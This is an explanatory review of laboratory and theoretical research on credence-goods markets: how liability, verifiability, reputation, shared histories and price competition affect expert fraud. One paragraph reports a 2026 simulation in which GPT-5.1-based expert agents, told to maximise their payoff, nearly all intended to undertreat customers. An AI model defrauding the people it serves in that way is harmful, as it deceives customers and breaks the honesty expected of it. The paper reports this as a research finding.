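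Dulleck and colleagues offer several reasons why liability worked so well and verifiability did not. First, undertreatment is almost the only fraud that leaves a customer with a loss. An overcharged customer still gains, but less, unless the price exceeds the 10 points that a cure is worth, and customers accepted such prices in only 0.3 percent of cases. People who mainly want to avoid losses will therefore trade once a rule excludes undertreatment. Second, undertreatment is the only fraud that customers can recognise afterwards, which may also put them off trading. Third, experts' own attitudes to fairness can undo the effect of verifiability but can do little to undo the effect of liability.

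Under liability, reputation had no clear benefit. When partners were assigned, trade was 6 percentage points lower with reputation than without it, and efficiency was 10 to 12 points lower, but none of these differences is significant.

The experiment's design somewhat favored liability over reputation. The software enforced liability perfectly and at no cost by removing the option of undertreating, so no court had to establish what happened and no expert escaped. Reputation depended on what four customers noticed, remembered and did about it. The experiment therefore shows that perfect liability works much better than private histories, but not how private histories compare with the imperfect liability that patients and car owners actually have.

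### Why private histories did so little

Dulleck and colleagues suspect that reputation made customers too trusting. Customers were more willing to visit experts when they could recognise them, but the experts did not treat them any better. If so, the opportunity to build a reputation may even leave customers worse off.

Customers in the unregulated market would have needed a lot of patience to use private histories well. At the average bill of 7.14, a visit is better than staying out only if the chance of undertreatment for a major problem is below about 25 percent. Suppose a customer starts out believing that 53 percent of experts always give the minor treatment and the rest are always honest. This is a simplification, since only 29 percent of the anonymous experts cheated every time and many were inconsistent, but it matches the overall undertreatment rate of 53 percent. An expert who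 always cheats still cures half of all customers, so one cure lowers the chance that the expert is a cheat only to 36 percent. A second cure from the same expert lowers it to 22 percent, and a third visit makes sense. But a customer meets each expert only about four times in the whole game, so half of those meetings are over before trust is justified. Few people will make two visits at a likely loss to get that far.

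Another explanation is that customers always discovered cheating in Huck's markets for experience goods, whereas experts selling credence goods may escape detection. This probably explains part of the difference in overall efficiency, but it does not fit the pattern of fraud. In the unregulated market, overcharging fell even though it is hard to detect, while undertreatment, which customers always notice, did not.

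Reputation may have reduced overcharging, the fraud that matters less, because experts could look honest more cheaply through their bills than through their treatments, though nobody has tested this. In the unregulated market with recognisable experts, an expert who sent an honest low bill gave up about 2.5 points, the gap between the two average posted prices, while curing a major problem cost 4. A low bill is also clear evidence of honesty, since a cured customer who paid the lower price knows they weren't cheated.

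Dulleck and colleagues also point out that customers in their experiment knew only about their own experiences with experts, and leave open whether reputation would work better if customers could see how an expert had treated others.

### What so few groups can show

A finding of "no significant effect" is weak evidence against an effect if the experiment had little chance of detecting one. Each market with reputation had 48 participants in six matching groups. Two of the anonymous markets with assigned partners had more groups, with 12 in the market that had neither liability nor verifiability and 11 in the market that had verifiability but no liability.

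Dulleck and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only which of two groups is higher, regardless of the size of the gap. With six groups in each market, there are 36 possible pairs of one group from each. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if the same market is higher in at least 31 of them. With 12 groups in one market and 6 in the other, the same market must be higher in at least 58 of 72 pairs.

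With so few groups, only large differences are likely to be statistically significant. If group averages follow a bell curve, an experiment with six groups on each side needs a true difference of about two standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. With 12 groups against 6, it needs about one and a half. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

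In the markets with verifiability, the fall in undertreatment from 60 to 38 percent was not significant, but the fall from 60 to 36 percent between the market with neither reputation nor choice and the market with both was significant. In the unregulated market, adding choice without reputation raised undertreatment from 53 to 73 percent, which was also not significant. These results suggest that the experiment could detect changes in undertreatment of somewhat more than 20 percentage points, but could easily have missed a true fall of 10 or 15 points.

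However, a fall of that size would not have made the unregulated market worth entering for customers. Cutting undertreatment by 10 percentage points adds half a point to the average value of a visit, because half of the customers have a major problem and a cure is worth 10 points. At unchanged prices, undertreatment would have had to fall by nearly 30 percentage points to raise that value from 0.25 to the 1.6 points available outside the market. The experiment would probably have detected such a large fall. It therefore provides good evidence that private histories did not make this market worth entering, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect on how experts treated people.

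Five of the table's 48 comparisons are significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. This is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap. Still, the rise in overtreatment under verifiability deserves some caution, since it is the only significant result among the eight comparisons for overtreatment. The rise in trade in the unregulated market is better supported because it appears both with and without choice.

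Reputation also had some effect in the anonymous markets. In those without liability or choice, customers traded in 57 percent of cases after an expert had cured them in the previous round, but in only 32 percent after an expert had undertreated them. Customers could not tell who had cheated them, so they traded less with everyone, which hurt the business of all four experts in the group, including the one who had cheated. Private histories improve on this by letting customers punish the right expert, but the experiment still compares targeted punishment with collective punishment, rather than with no punishment.

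Dulleck and colleagues have deposited the data they collected in Austria between 2005 and 2009 in a public archive. A sensible first use would be to test the two verifiability comparisons together, with 17 groups on one side and 12 on the other. The combined fall in undertreatment, about 20 points, might well be significant.

### Who gets counted

Experimenters observe fraud only when a customer goes to an expert. If reputation changes who trades with whom, the measured fraud rate can change even if no expert behaves differently.

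This effect can be large. Suppose that half of the experts are always honest, that the other half always give the minor treatment, and that customers will visit any expert who has not yet undertreated them. Over 16 rounds with random matching, a customer visits each honest expert 4 times on average, but each cheat only about 1.8 times. Measured undertreatment is then 31 percent, compared with 50 percent if customers could not recognise experts and kept visiting. The 19-point fall comes entirely from customers avoiding cheats, since no expert's behaviour changes.

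In the markets with verifiability, the observed falls were 22 and 17 points, so sorting might account for most of them. Customers benefit either way, but sorting steers them away from cheats without making the cheats more honest. In the unregulated market, sorting makes the result look worse for reputation. If customers had consistently avoided experts who had undertreated them, the measured rate should have dropped even with no change in conduct, but it stayed the same. Either customers did not use their histories to avoid these experts, or some experts treated people worse once customers could recognise them.

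Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues (2012), in *The Good, the Bad and the Naive*, formally tested for selection of this kind, but only in the anonymous markets. Using the 697 visits in the two markets without reputation, liability or choice, they jointly modelled the customer's decision to enter and the expert's decision to treat properly. The estimated correlation between unobserved influences on the two decisions was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They had expected this, because a customer who faces an anonymous expert knows only the posted prices. The result cannot be carried over to markets with reputation, where customers know more and are meant to act on it.

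One solution is to ask experts what they would do for each customer before they learn who is coming. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did this in a simulation of the 2011 markets with choice, using agents based on the language model GPT-5.1 in place of people. When the instructions gave the expert agents no particular goal, they intended to cheat slightly less often if customers could recognise them, and total earnings over 16 rounds rose from 234 to 322. When the instructions told them to maximise their own payoff, nearly all intended to undertreat whether or not customers could recognise them, and reputation reduced total earnings from about 15 points a round to 10. Erlei and Meub report that the benefits of reputation were less stable among the agents than among people, and often reversed. The agents also entered the market more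 readily than people did and concentrated on fewer experts, so their choices are a poor guide to what the students would have done. But the method would work equally well with human experts, and it would separate reform from sorting.

### Does the effect depend on the price?

Dulleck and colleagues also analysed all 16 markets together in a regression that estimates how each feature of a market shifts the probability of fraud. In this regression, the effect of reputation on undertreatment depends on prices. Its coefficient of −1.69 is large and statistically significant, and appears to contradict the averages, but it applies only to a hypothetical market in which both prices are zero. Each point on the high price adds 0.31 to the coefficient, and each point on the low price subtracts 0.11, although the second effect is not significant.

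| High price | Net coefficient, ignoring the low price | Net coefficient at a low price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.69 + 1.55 = −0.14 | −0.69 |
| 8 | −1.69 + 2.48 = +0.79 | +0.24 |

On these estimates, reputation reduces undertreatment when the high price is 5 and increases it when the high price is 8. At the average prices customers accepted in the unregulated market with reputation, 5.09 and 7.60, the net coefficient is +0.11. When the chance of undertreatment is near one half, that is an increase of about 4 percentage points, close to the observed increase of 3 points. Verifiability adds a further −0.63, and the net coefficient at the average prices in that market is −0.57, which fits the fall from 60 to 38 percent. The regression is consistent with the raw figures where the computer assigned partners.

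The result on prices differs between versions of the paper. A higher price gives an honest expert more profit to protect, so reputation should work better at 8 than at 5. But in the 2009 working paper, Dulleck and colleagues ran a similar regression on the same number of cases (1,225) and got the opposite signs. Reputation had a coefficient of +2.20, and every point on either price subtracted 0.18. With a low price of 5, the net effect of reputation is therefore +0.40 when the high price is 5 and −0.14 when it is 8. The later version adds terms for combinations of rules and market conditions, which were enough to reverse the pattern. At the average prices in the unregulated market, both versions give a net effect close to zero.

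The later regression also fits the data poorly in markets with competition. When customers can choose their expert, it adds 1.84 to reputation's coefficient. At the average prices in those markets, this implies that reputation made undertreatment much more common, but the observed rate fell both with and without verifiability.

One problem is that experts chose their own prices. Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues found that anonymous experts who posted 6 and 8 were more likely than others to treat customers properly, but the link disappeared when the computer set the prices. The link had come from honest experts choosing those prices, rather than from any effect of the prices on honesty. A regression on self-chosen prices mixes the incentive a price creates with the character of the expert who posts it. To find out whether reputation needs a high price to work, an experimenter has to set the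 prices.

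## The case that reputation can do harm

In the least regulated markets that Dulleck and colleagues studied, customers visited recognisable experts more often than anonymous ones but earned less. Some theorists expect greater harm, arguing that an expert who would be honest if nobody kept a record may start giving the wrong treatment once customers can look up the expert's record, and that customers who expect this will stay away altogether.

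Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) presents the best-known model of this kind. A good mechanic wants to repair every car correctly, but customers cannot tell him from a bad mechanic who replaces every engine. His attempts to protect his reputation eliminate all the gains that he and his customers could have made from trade.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, traces the idea behind the model back to a 1990 article on financial advisers by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. If most people expect one asset to do better than another, an adviser who recommends the favourite looks cleverer on average, so she may recommend it even when her own information favours the other. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, an adviser wants exactly what her client wants, but cares so much about keeping the client's trust for the future that her current advice contains no information. In most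 reputation models, a good seller stands out by working harder, which customers like, but in these models the good adviser or mechanic stands out by doing something that hurts customers.

### A mechanic who is afraid to replace engines

One mechanic faces an endless series of customers, each of whom comes once. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each customer decides whether to hire him. If she does, he diagnoses the car and does one of the two repairs. Later customers can look up which repair he did on every earlier car, but not which repair the car needed or whether the repair worked. If a customer doesn't hire him, later customers learn only that she stayed away.

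The model has no prices, so a mechanic can overtreat or undertreat but not overcharge.

The customer gains *u* from the right repair, loses *w* from the wrong one and gets 0 if she stays away. The good mechanic receives the same payoff as his customer, so he has no financial reason to cheat. Ely and Välimäki assume that *w* is larger than *u*, and their argument depends on it. A bad mechanic gives the right repair half the time by luck. If *u* and *w* were both 1, his customers would break even on average and have no reason to avoid him. If *w* were 2 instead, they would lose an average of 0.5 per visit.

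A customer then loses half a point on average with a bad mechanic and gains 1 with a good, honest one. If *m* is the chance that the mechanic is bad, hiring him is worth

(1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5*m*,

which is positive as long as *m* is below two-thirds.

An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is bad rises from *m* to 2*m*/(1 + *m*). A single tune-up proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one. If customers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that he is bad, one replacement raises it to 18 percent, and further replacements with no tune-up in between raise it to 31, 47, 64 and then 78 percent. Customers who trust a good mechanic to be honest will therefore still come after four replacements in a row, but not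 after five.

Now suppose that the first four cars all needed new engines and that the fifth does too. If the mechanic replaces the engine, he earns 1 point and never sees another customer. If he does a tune-up, he shares the customer's loss of 2 points but proves that he is not the bad mechanic, so he earns 1 point from every later customer. The tune-up leaves him 3 points worse off today than replacing the engine would. With a discount factor of *d*, the later business is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) points, which is more than 3 if *d* is above 0.75. For other payoffs, Wolitzky gives the cut-off as (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*).

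A patient good mechanic will therefore give the fifth customer a tune-up whatever her car needs. A mechanic who tunes up every car is right only half the time, so she would lose half a point on average, the same as with a mechanic who replaces every engine. She can work this out, so she stays away no matter how sure she is that he is good.

But if the fifth customer will not come after four replacements, the fourth replacement already ends the mechanic's business. He will therefore avoid the fourth replacement too, so the fourth customer stays away, and then so do the third, second and first. Nobody hires him, even though he is 90 percent likely to be good and wants to repair cars correctly.

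This outcome is strange because the original danger was small. If customers trusted a good mechanic to be honest, he would lose them only if the first five cars all needed engines, which happens one time in 32. If nobody kept a record, every customer would hire him, because even with a 10 percent risk of a bad mechanic, her expected gain is 0.85 points. A good mechanic would then have no reason to do the wrong repair.

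Making bad mechanics rarer doesn't solve the problem. If only one in a thousand is bad, it takes eleven replacements in a row to drive trusting customers away, but the same reasoning still leads back to the first customer. Compromising doesn't help the good mechanic either, because the fewer engines customers expect him to replace, the more each replacement suggests that he is bad. If he replaces only half of the engines that need it, he replaces a quarter of all engines, against the bad mechanic's 100 percent, so each replacement multiplies the odds that he is bad by four instead of two.

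The argument so far assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption, there can be equilibria in which customers sometimes hire him, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient. This reverses the usual result for experience goods, where patience makes sellers more honest.

### The general conditions

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features of the mechanic's market that cause the collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and an expert without customers must be unable to show what he would have done for them. Everything he can do to attract customers must risk producing a result that bad experts produce more often. He must also be able to reduce that risk by doing something customers do not want, as the mechanic does with unsuitable tune-ups.

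Customers must also be unable to punish the expert more harshly than by leaving, because fear of a harsher punishment could keep the expert honest. The market can collapse even without this condition when customers can see only two kinds of result, such as an engine replacement or a tune-up. If these conditions hold and bad experts are common enough compared with experts who are honest no matter what, a very patient expert earns about as much as one with no customers.

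These conditions can also arise outside repairs. Ely and colleagues mention doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund, whose help a government may decline for fear of bad advice. They also describe a teacher whose students fill in evaluations. A bad teacher teaches poorly and manipulates the evaluations so that they are always good. A good teacher usually earns good evaluations honestly, but each one makes her look slightly more like a bad teacher. If she cares enough about future enrolment, she is tempted to teach badly to get a poor evaluation, which would prove that she does not manipulate them. Students foresee this, so they do not take the class.

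It seems unlikely that many teachers have reasoned this way. But the example shows that the argument depends heavily on the kind of bad expert customers have in mind. A good evaluation is suspicious only because the bad teacher people fear always gets one, just as an engine replacement is suspicious only because the bad mechanic they fear always replaces the engine.

### What can prevent the collapse

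Some experts may be incorruptible, meaning they stay honest even when a wrong treatment would save their business. In the example, customers will hire a mechanic if there is at least a one-in-three chance that he is incorruptible, no matter what they expect from the others. A good mechanic who is willing to give a wrong treatment to protect his business can then tune up the first car, lose half a point on average, and have a good reputation from the second customer onwards. But small numbers of incorruptible experts do not help much. Ely and colleagues show that when incorruptible and bad experts are both rare, the incorruptible ones must outnumber the bad ones many times over, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer.

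A good expert can also prove himself by giving money away. If the mechanic can give each customer at least half a point, the customer no longer loses on average, even if he gives every car the same repair. He can then replace an engine and add the gift, which proves that he is good because the bad mechanic never gives anything. A smaller gift has no effect, because customers who expected the wrong repair half the time would still refuse to come.

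Ely and colleagues show that the problem can persist even when later customers can find out whether each car ran properly after its repair. This information can be very accurate, as long as a correct repair sometimes fails and a wrong one sometimes appears to work. The result requires a sufficiently patient expert, and for any given level of patience, the theorem no longer guarantees a collapse once customers can observe the expert's conduct almost perfectly. If they can observe it perfectly, including whether each repair was necessary, a good expert can usually prove himself by being honest once.

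Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss can be avoided when customers, too, have long-run objectives. This is probably because customers who expect to return can use what they learn from trying a doubtful expert, information that would otherwise benefit only later customers. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, a later theoretical paper on markets for expertise, is less encouraging about long relationships. In its model, both good and bad experts want to keep their client for as long as possible, which can badly distort their behaviour unless expert and client settle on an extremely wasteful pattern.

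Another possible remedy is to let customers see only an expert's recent work. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* applies this idea to the mechanic and finds that no cut-off works well. If customers can look far back, a run of engine replacements keeps them away, and their absence then deters later customers too. If they can look back only a short way, the market survives, but only because they never learn enough to change their decisions.

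### Why the standard laboratory game is a poor place to look for it

The standard credence goods game lacks several of these conditions. Customers return and always notice undertreatment, so an expert who withheld the major treatment to look honest would get caught whenever a customer needed it.

Without verifiability, an expert who is afraid of sending too many high bills can also look honest without harming the customer, by giving the major treatment and charging the low price. At prices of 6 and 8, the expert earns 2 points less and the customer benefits, much as with the mechanic's gift. Under verifiability, an expert can avoid a high bill only by withholding the major treatment. If bad reputation occurs in these experiments, it should therefore be in the markets with verifiability but no liability.

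The results from those markets suggest the opposite. When partners were assigned, reputation was associated with less undertreatment, more overtreatment and more trade, but only the increase in overtreatment was statistically significant.

The reason may be that customers in this game fear a different kind of cheat. Under verifiability, at prices such as 6 and 8, they have reason to fear an expert who gives everybody the minor treatment. An honest minor treatment then looks slightly suspicious and a major one looks reassuring, so an expert who worries about appearances would give the major treatment too often. Ely and Välimäki's argument applies equally well here, since their model treats the two kinds of wrong repair alike. The extra overtreatment could be a mild form of this effect, but the extra trade is hard to reconcile with a market collapse.

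### The harm grows with the number of customers

Ely and Välimäki's mechanic has an endless series of customers, whereas an expert in the laboratory eventually reaches the last one. Reworking the example with no discounting and a fixed number of customers, known to everyone, shows how much this difference matters.

The last customer can trust a good mechanic, because he has no later business to protect. When only a few customers remain, doing a tune-up to protect his reputation is still not worth the 3 points he would lose. After four engine replacements and no tune-ups, he will be honest if three or fewer customers are still to come after the present one, assuming he does the right repair whenever he is indifferent. If four are still to come, he will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so the present customer stays away.

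After three replacements, he starts being honest a little earlier. Suppose five customers are still to come and the present car needs a new engine. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 points now and earns 5 later, a total of 3. If he replaces the engine, he earns 1 point now. The next customer stays away, but the one after that hires him. He earns 1 point for her repair, and there is an even chance that her car needs only a tune-up, which would prove him good and bring in the last three customers. Her visit is therefore worth 2.5 points on average, which brings the total to 3.5, so he replaces the engine. With six customers still to come, the tune-up would be worth 4 points in total, and he would choose it instead.

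Continuing in this way back to the start gives the following cut-offs.

| Engines replaced so far, with no tune-up | Chance that he is bad | Customers hire him only if the number still to come is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11 |
| 1 | 18% | 9 |
| 2 | 31% | 7 |
| 3 | 47% | 5 |
| 4 | 64% | 3 |
| 5 | 78% | They never hire him |

When a good mechanic has 12 potential customers, the first one hires him, and he earns about 11 points on average. He would earn 12 if nobody kept a record, so the record reduces his earnings by only 9 percent. With 16 customers, the first four don't hire him and he still earns about 11 points, which is 31 percent less than he would earn without a record. With 100 customers, the first 88 don't hire him, and he loses 89 percent. Having more than 12 customers adds nothing to his earnings, because he cannot convince anyone that he will be honest until only 12 are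 left.

A short experiment would therefore produce only a little harm even if every participant behaved as the theory predicts. An experimenter would need to start with more bad experts to see more harm in a short session. If the initial chance that an expert is bad were 47 percent, customers would still hire an expert without a record, but making a good expert's record visible would cut their earnings from ten customers by more than half.

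### People in the mechanic's place

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is reputation good or bad?*, tested the theory in laboratory games where reputation could either help or hurt the expert. As Mimra and colleagues describe the design, some experts had payoffs in line with the customer's and others did not. Experts knew which kind they were and which available project was best for the customer, while customers knew neither. Customers met each expert once, in random order, and decided whether to deal with them. Grosskopf and Sarin varied whether customers could see the expert's earlier choices. Experts did not compete on price, and customers could not choose among them.

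This setup is close to the one Ely and Välimäki describe. The customer can refuse to deal, never meets the same expert again, and learns about the expert only from past choices. Comparing visible with hidden records also isolates the effect of reputation, because the mix of good and bad experts is the same in both.

Grosskopf and Sarin found that reputation seldom harmed the expert, and that where it helped, it helped less than theory suggests. When concern for reputation conflicted with other-regarding preferences, experts acted on the latter. In summarising this result, Mimra and colleagues make the stronger claim that reputation always raised the expert's payoff, even where theory predicts harm. "Seldom harmful" is the safer reading because it is Grosskopf and Sarin's own.

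The mechanic's two motives conflict when a car needs a new engine but another replacement would drive customers away. To protect his reputation, he has to sacrifice the present customer for the sake of later business, which many people may find hard to do to someone who has just trusted them. Suppose that a good expert counts the present customer's gain or loss a second time, on top of his own payoff, but gives no extra weight to later customers. He then loses 6 points instead of 3 by doing the unsuitable tune-up, and he needs more than six later customers, rather than more than three, to make it worthwhile. With an endless series of customers, the required discount factor rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. Moderate sympathy could therefore prevent the harm in a short game, but an expert with a long enough career would still be tempted.

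Sympathy among the supposedly bad experts could have the same effect. Ely and Välimäki's bad mechanic replaces every engine or, in another version of the model, earns money from each replacement. A participant given a bad expert's payoffs in an experiment may still be reluctant to cheat. In the example, if such participants replaced fewer than two-thirds of the engines that needed only a tune-up, customers would gain on average even from hiring them, and a good expert would have no reason to worry about being mistaken for a bad one.

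Experts' concern for their customers may also explain why reputation helped less than expected. If many experts treat customers decently even when nobody can see their record, making the record visible corrects less bad behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some participants didn't follow the theory's long chain of reasoning. With a 10 percent chance of a bad mechanic, the first customer has to think five steps ahead to see why she should stay away, and most people probably don't. An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing the human customers with a computer that leaves after a fixed number of suspicious choices. Experts would then know exactly what an honest choice would cost them, and their dishonest choices wouldn't hurt a real customer.

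Grosskopf and Sarin's results make it hard to believe that a slight suspicion is enough to shut down a market of real people. They are weaker evidence about experts who expect hundreds more customers. The theory predicts the most harm in that case, and sympathy for one customer matters least compared with future business. Unlike the mechanic in Ely and Välimäki's model, though, such experts usually have some returning customers, and they can cut their prices or explain a diagnosis.

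Mimra and colleagues found more fraud in one of their markets when customers could see everyone's history, though the difference in undertreatment was not significant. They mention bad reputation but attribute the result to falling prices rather than to good experts trying to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

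## Whether price competition and shared records change the result

In the markets where Dulleck and colleagues let customers choose their expert, reputation did little to reduce undertreatment. Customers may have seen too little of each expert's record, or experts may have had too little to lose. In their experiment, anonymous experts posted an average high price of 7.3 when the computer assigned partners, but only 5.7 when customers chose. An expert who always charges 5.7 and cures every problem earns an average of 1.7 points from a single customer, barely more than the 1.6 points an expert gets with no customers.

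Showing customers everyone's history should make experts more honest if the problem was that customers saw too little. If the problem was low prices, preventing experts from undercutting one another should help.

Mimra and colleagues tested both explanations in one experiment. They recruited 256 people in Cologne in 2012 and divided them among four versions of the standard game, with eight matching groups in each. In all four, customers could recognise the experts and choose among them, but neither liability nor verifiability protected them. The versions differed in whether customers saw only their own history or everyone's, and in whether experts set their own prices or had to accept fixed ones. Another 64 people played with a different pair of fixed prices, as a check.

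### The fixed prices and the first nine rounds

Everyone in the main fixed-price markets knew from the start that the prices would be 4 and 8 in rounds 1 to 9, and 0 and 3 in rounds 10 to 16.

At 4 and 8, both markups are 2 points, so an expert who treats and bills honestly earns the same from every customer. Some regulated markets work this way, such as German family medicine, where doctors receive the same fee for any short consultation. The pair was also realistic for this game, because experts who set their own prices posted 4 and 8 or 3 and 7 more often than any other pair. Theory suggested a high price of 5, but the major treatment costs 6, and Mimra and colleagues worried that making experts take a loss would itself cause undertreatment. Even with equal markups, experts can still gain by cheating, because customers cannot see the treatment.

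In the reputation equilibrium, good treatment ends after round 9, and the later high price of 3 comes from the final rounds. An expert who cures a major problem at that price loses at least 3 points. Mimra and colleagues therefore compare the markets only over rounds 1 to 9.

### What theory predicts

When prices are fixed at 4 and 8, a customer who expects to be cheated should stay out of the market. If customers trade in the first nine rounds, they must expect good treatment, and theory then predicts no undertreatment. When experts compete on price, customers can also trade in a market where prices are low and experts always undertreat. Mimra and colleagues therefore expected less undertreatment with fixed prices than with price competition.

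They also conjectured that public histories would reduce undertreatment under both price rules by helping customers settle on the same expert.

They expected public histories to reduce overcharging only when prices were fixed, because only then does the equilibrium described earlier exist, in which one expert charges all four customers the low price for seven rounds. The temptation to abandon it is greatest in round 1. If all four customers have major problems, an expert who undertreats them and charges 8 gains 32 points immediately. Sticking to the low price is worth 34.4 points later, mainly because the expert can charge everyone 8 in rounds 8 and 9. An eighth round at the low price would eliminate this 2.4-point advantage.

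### Results in rounds 1 to 9

| Prices | Histories | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Trade | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 and 8 | Private | 31% | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Fixed at 4 and 8 | Public | 24% | 41% | 96% | 84% |
| Set by experts | Private | 58% | 78% | Over 85% | 59% |
| Set by experts | Public | 63% | 87% | Over 85% | 63% |
| Fixed at 3 and 7 (check) | Private | 28% | 68% | Not reported | 77% |
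| Fixed at 3 and 7 (check) | Public | 33% | 70% | Not reported | 76% |

These figures come from the September 2013 working paper. The abstract of Mimra and colleagues' 2016 article has the same main conclusions: fraud is significantly higher under price competition, and more information for customers does not necessarily reduce it.

The next table lists the p-values for the four main conditions. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

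| Comparison | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive against fixed prices, all markets | below 0.001 | 0.019 |
| The same, private histories only | 0.009 | 0.834 |
| The same, public histories only | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Public against private histories, fixed prices | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| Public against private histories, competitive prices | 0.916 | 0.093 |

Price competition made by far the largest difference. Experts undertreated 61 percent of customers with major problems when they set their own prices and 28 percent when prices were fixed. The gap is large and significant with both kinds of history.

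Public histories did not reduce undertreatment when experts competed on price. Mimra and colleagues found undertreatment of 58 percent with private histories and 63 percent with public ones. In the same rounds of the earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, it was 61 percent with anonymous experts and 59 percent with private histories. Undertreatment under price competition was therefore about as common whether customers knew nothing about an expert's past, only their own part of it, or all of it. This is strong evidence that reputation did not fail in the earlier experiment simply because customers saw too little.

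The timing of undertreatment suggests that experts in the fixed-price markets were protecting future business. Undertreatment averaged 23 percent over the first eight rounds and 28 percent over the first nine, which implies that it jumped to about 65 percent in round 9. Prices in round 9 were still 4 and 8, so the only change was in what experts could earn later. From round 10 onwards, a customer would bring in just 1 point, and an expert with a single customer would have been better off with none, so most experts had little reason to protect their reputation in round 9. The further rise to 87 percent in rounds 10 to 16 is weaker evidence, because a price of 3 would have discouraged good treatment anyway.

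### What public histories changed

With prices fixed at 4 and 8, public histories raised trade from 73 to 96 percent, a significant increase (p = 0.042). Undertreatment was 7 percentage points lower and overcharging 30 points lower, but with only eight markets in each condition, neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Overcharging also remained high in three of the eight markets with public histories, despite the lower average.

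When experts set their own prices, undertreatment was 5 points higher with public histories, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overcharging was 9 points higher. Mimra and colleagues call this increase significant, but its p-value of 0.093 meets only their standard for "weakly significant". *Three Essays on Credence Goods* (Waibel, 2013), a doctoral thesis that analyses the same main experiment, uses that weaker term. In one of Mimra and colleagues' regressions, the increase is significant at the 5 percent level, but that regression does not allow for people in the same market influencing one another. The regression that does allow for this finds no significant difference, so the increase is better treated as tentative.

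There is firmer evidence that the effect of public histories on overcharging depends on the price rule. In the regression that allows for links within markets, the benefit of public histories was 39 percentage points larger with fixed prices than with competitive ones, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. For undertreatment, the difference was about 12 points and not significant.

Many experts avoided overcharging by sending accurate bills, perhaps because customers could see who charged everybody the high price. Theory had predicted that experts would instead charge everyone the low price in the early rounds, even customers with major problems, but Mimra and colleagues found almost no such undercharging.

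The benefit disappeared in the check with prices of 3 and 7, where experts overcharged about 70 percent of the time with either kind of history. An honest expert earns 2 points from each customer at 4 and 8 but only 1 point at 3 and 7, so at the lower prices an honest expert with one customer would earn more with none. The predicted equilibrium is also harder to sustain at those prices. By the same calculation as before, it allows only five rounds of low bills instead of seven, and the expert loses an average of 1 point per customer in each. But the check had only four markets for each kind of history, too few to show much about the difference between the two kinds.

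Mimra and colleagues suggest that feedback sites are better suited to markets with regulated prices, such as medicine, than to those where experts compete on price, such as car repairs. Their results for overcharging at 4 and 8 fit this advice. However, customers in the experiment could see every bill, while the German site Arztnavigator, their medical example, publishes patients' opinions of their doctors but, as Waibel notes, nothing about charges.

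### Less fraud, but at a higher price

Fixed prices significantly raised efficiency (p = 0.008). The table measures efficiency on a scale from the smallest to the largest surplus each market could have produced, so zero no longer means the absence of trade. On this scale, competitive markets with private histories score 59 percent, while Dulleck and colleagues reported 14 percent for the same design over all 16 rounds. Waibel's thesis defines efficiency differently and gives 61 percent, rather than the table's 70, for fixed prices with private histories. It attributes this low figure to several customers who stayed out for almost the whole game. In the thesis, fixed prices significantly improve efficiency when histories are public (p = 0.010) but not when they are private (p = 0.563).

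On the scale used earlier, where zero means no trade, efficiency is about 49 percent with fixed prices and private histories, 71 percent with fixed prices and public histories, and between 27 and 37 percent in the competitive markets. These are rough estimates that assume each active expert has one customer and nobody overtreats.

Customers did not necessarily share in these gains. Judging by the fraud rates, at fixed prices of 4 and 8 they earned about 1.1 points a visit with private histories and 2.1 with public ones. Staying out earned 1.6 points, which may explain why more than a quarter of customers with private histories did so. In the competitive markets, customers were cheated more often but paid less, an average of 5.38 points with private histories and 5.15 with public ones. They earned about 1.7 points a visit, if those averages hold for the first nine rounds. At fixed prices of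 3 and 7, they earned about 2 points or slightly more with either kind of history, so customers with private histories gained a good deal from the lower fixed prices.

### How experts win back the customers they cheated

Mimra and colleagues trace the fraud in the competitive markets to price cuts. The high price an expert posted averaged 7.30 before that expert's first undertreatment and 6.04 afterwards. Customers were significantly more likely to return to an expert who had undertreated them than customers in the fixed-price markets, where experts could not offer discounts. The price cut was larger with public histories, at 1.54 points compared with 1.23, perhaps because an expert with a bad public record has to win back all four customers instead of one.

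Customers who accept such an offer may be choosing sensibly. Half of them have a major problem and a cure is worth 10 points, so a price cut of 1.26 points is worth as much as a 25-percentage-point reduction in the chance of undertreatment. A customer who thinks the other experts are only slightly more honest is better off returning to the cheaper one. But the discount also removes most of the expert's profit from treating customers well, because at a high price of 6.04 the expert barely breaks even on a major treatment.

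Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the same two effects in their survey: customers punish undertreatment less when experts can change their prices, and lower prices make a good reputation less valuable. Price competition also made outcomes somewhat worse in the experience-goods markets that Huck and colleagues studied, but Mimra and colleagues estimate that its effects on fraud and efficiency are about twice as large for credence goods.

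The comparison of prices before and after the first undertreatment probably overstates the discount, because prices in the competitive markets fell over time anyway. A better test would compare the prices that experts who had already undertreated and experts who had not charged in the same round. The price cuts may also have caused the undertreatment. An expert might cut prices to attract business, then stop curing major problems because curing them is no longer profitable. In that case, price competition would still cause undertreatment, but not by helping cheats recover from a bad reputation.

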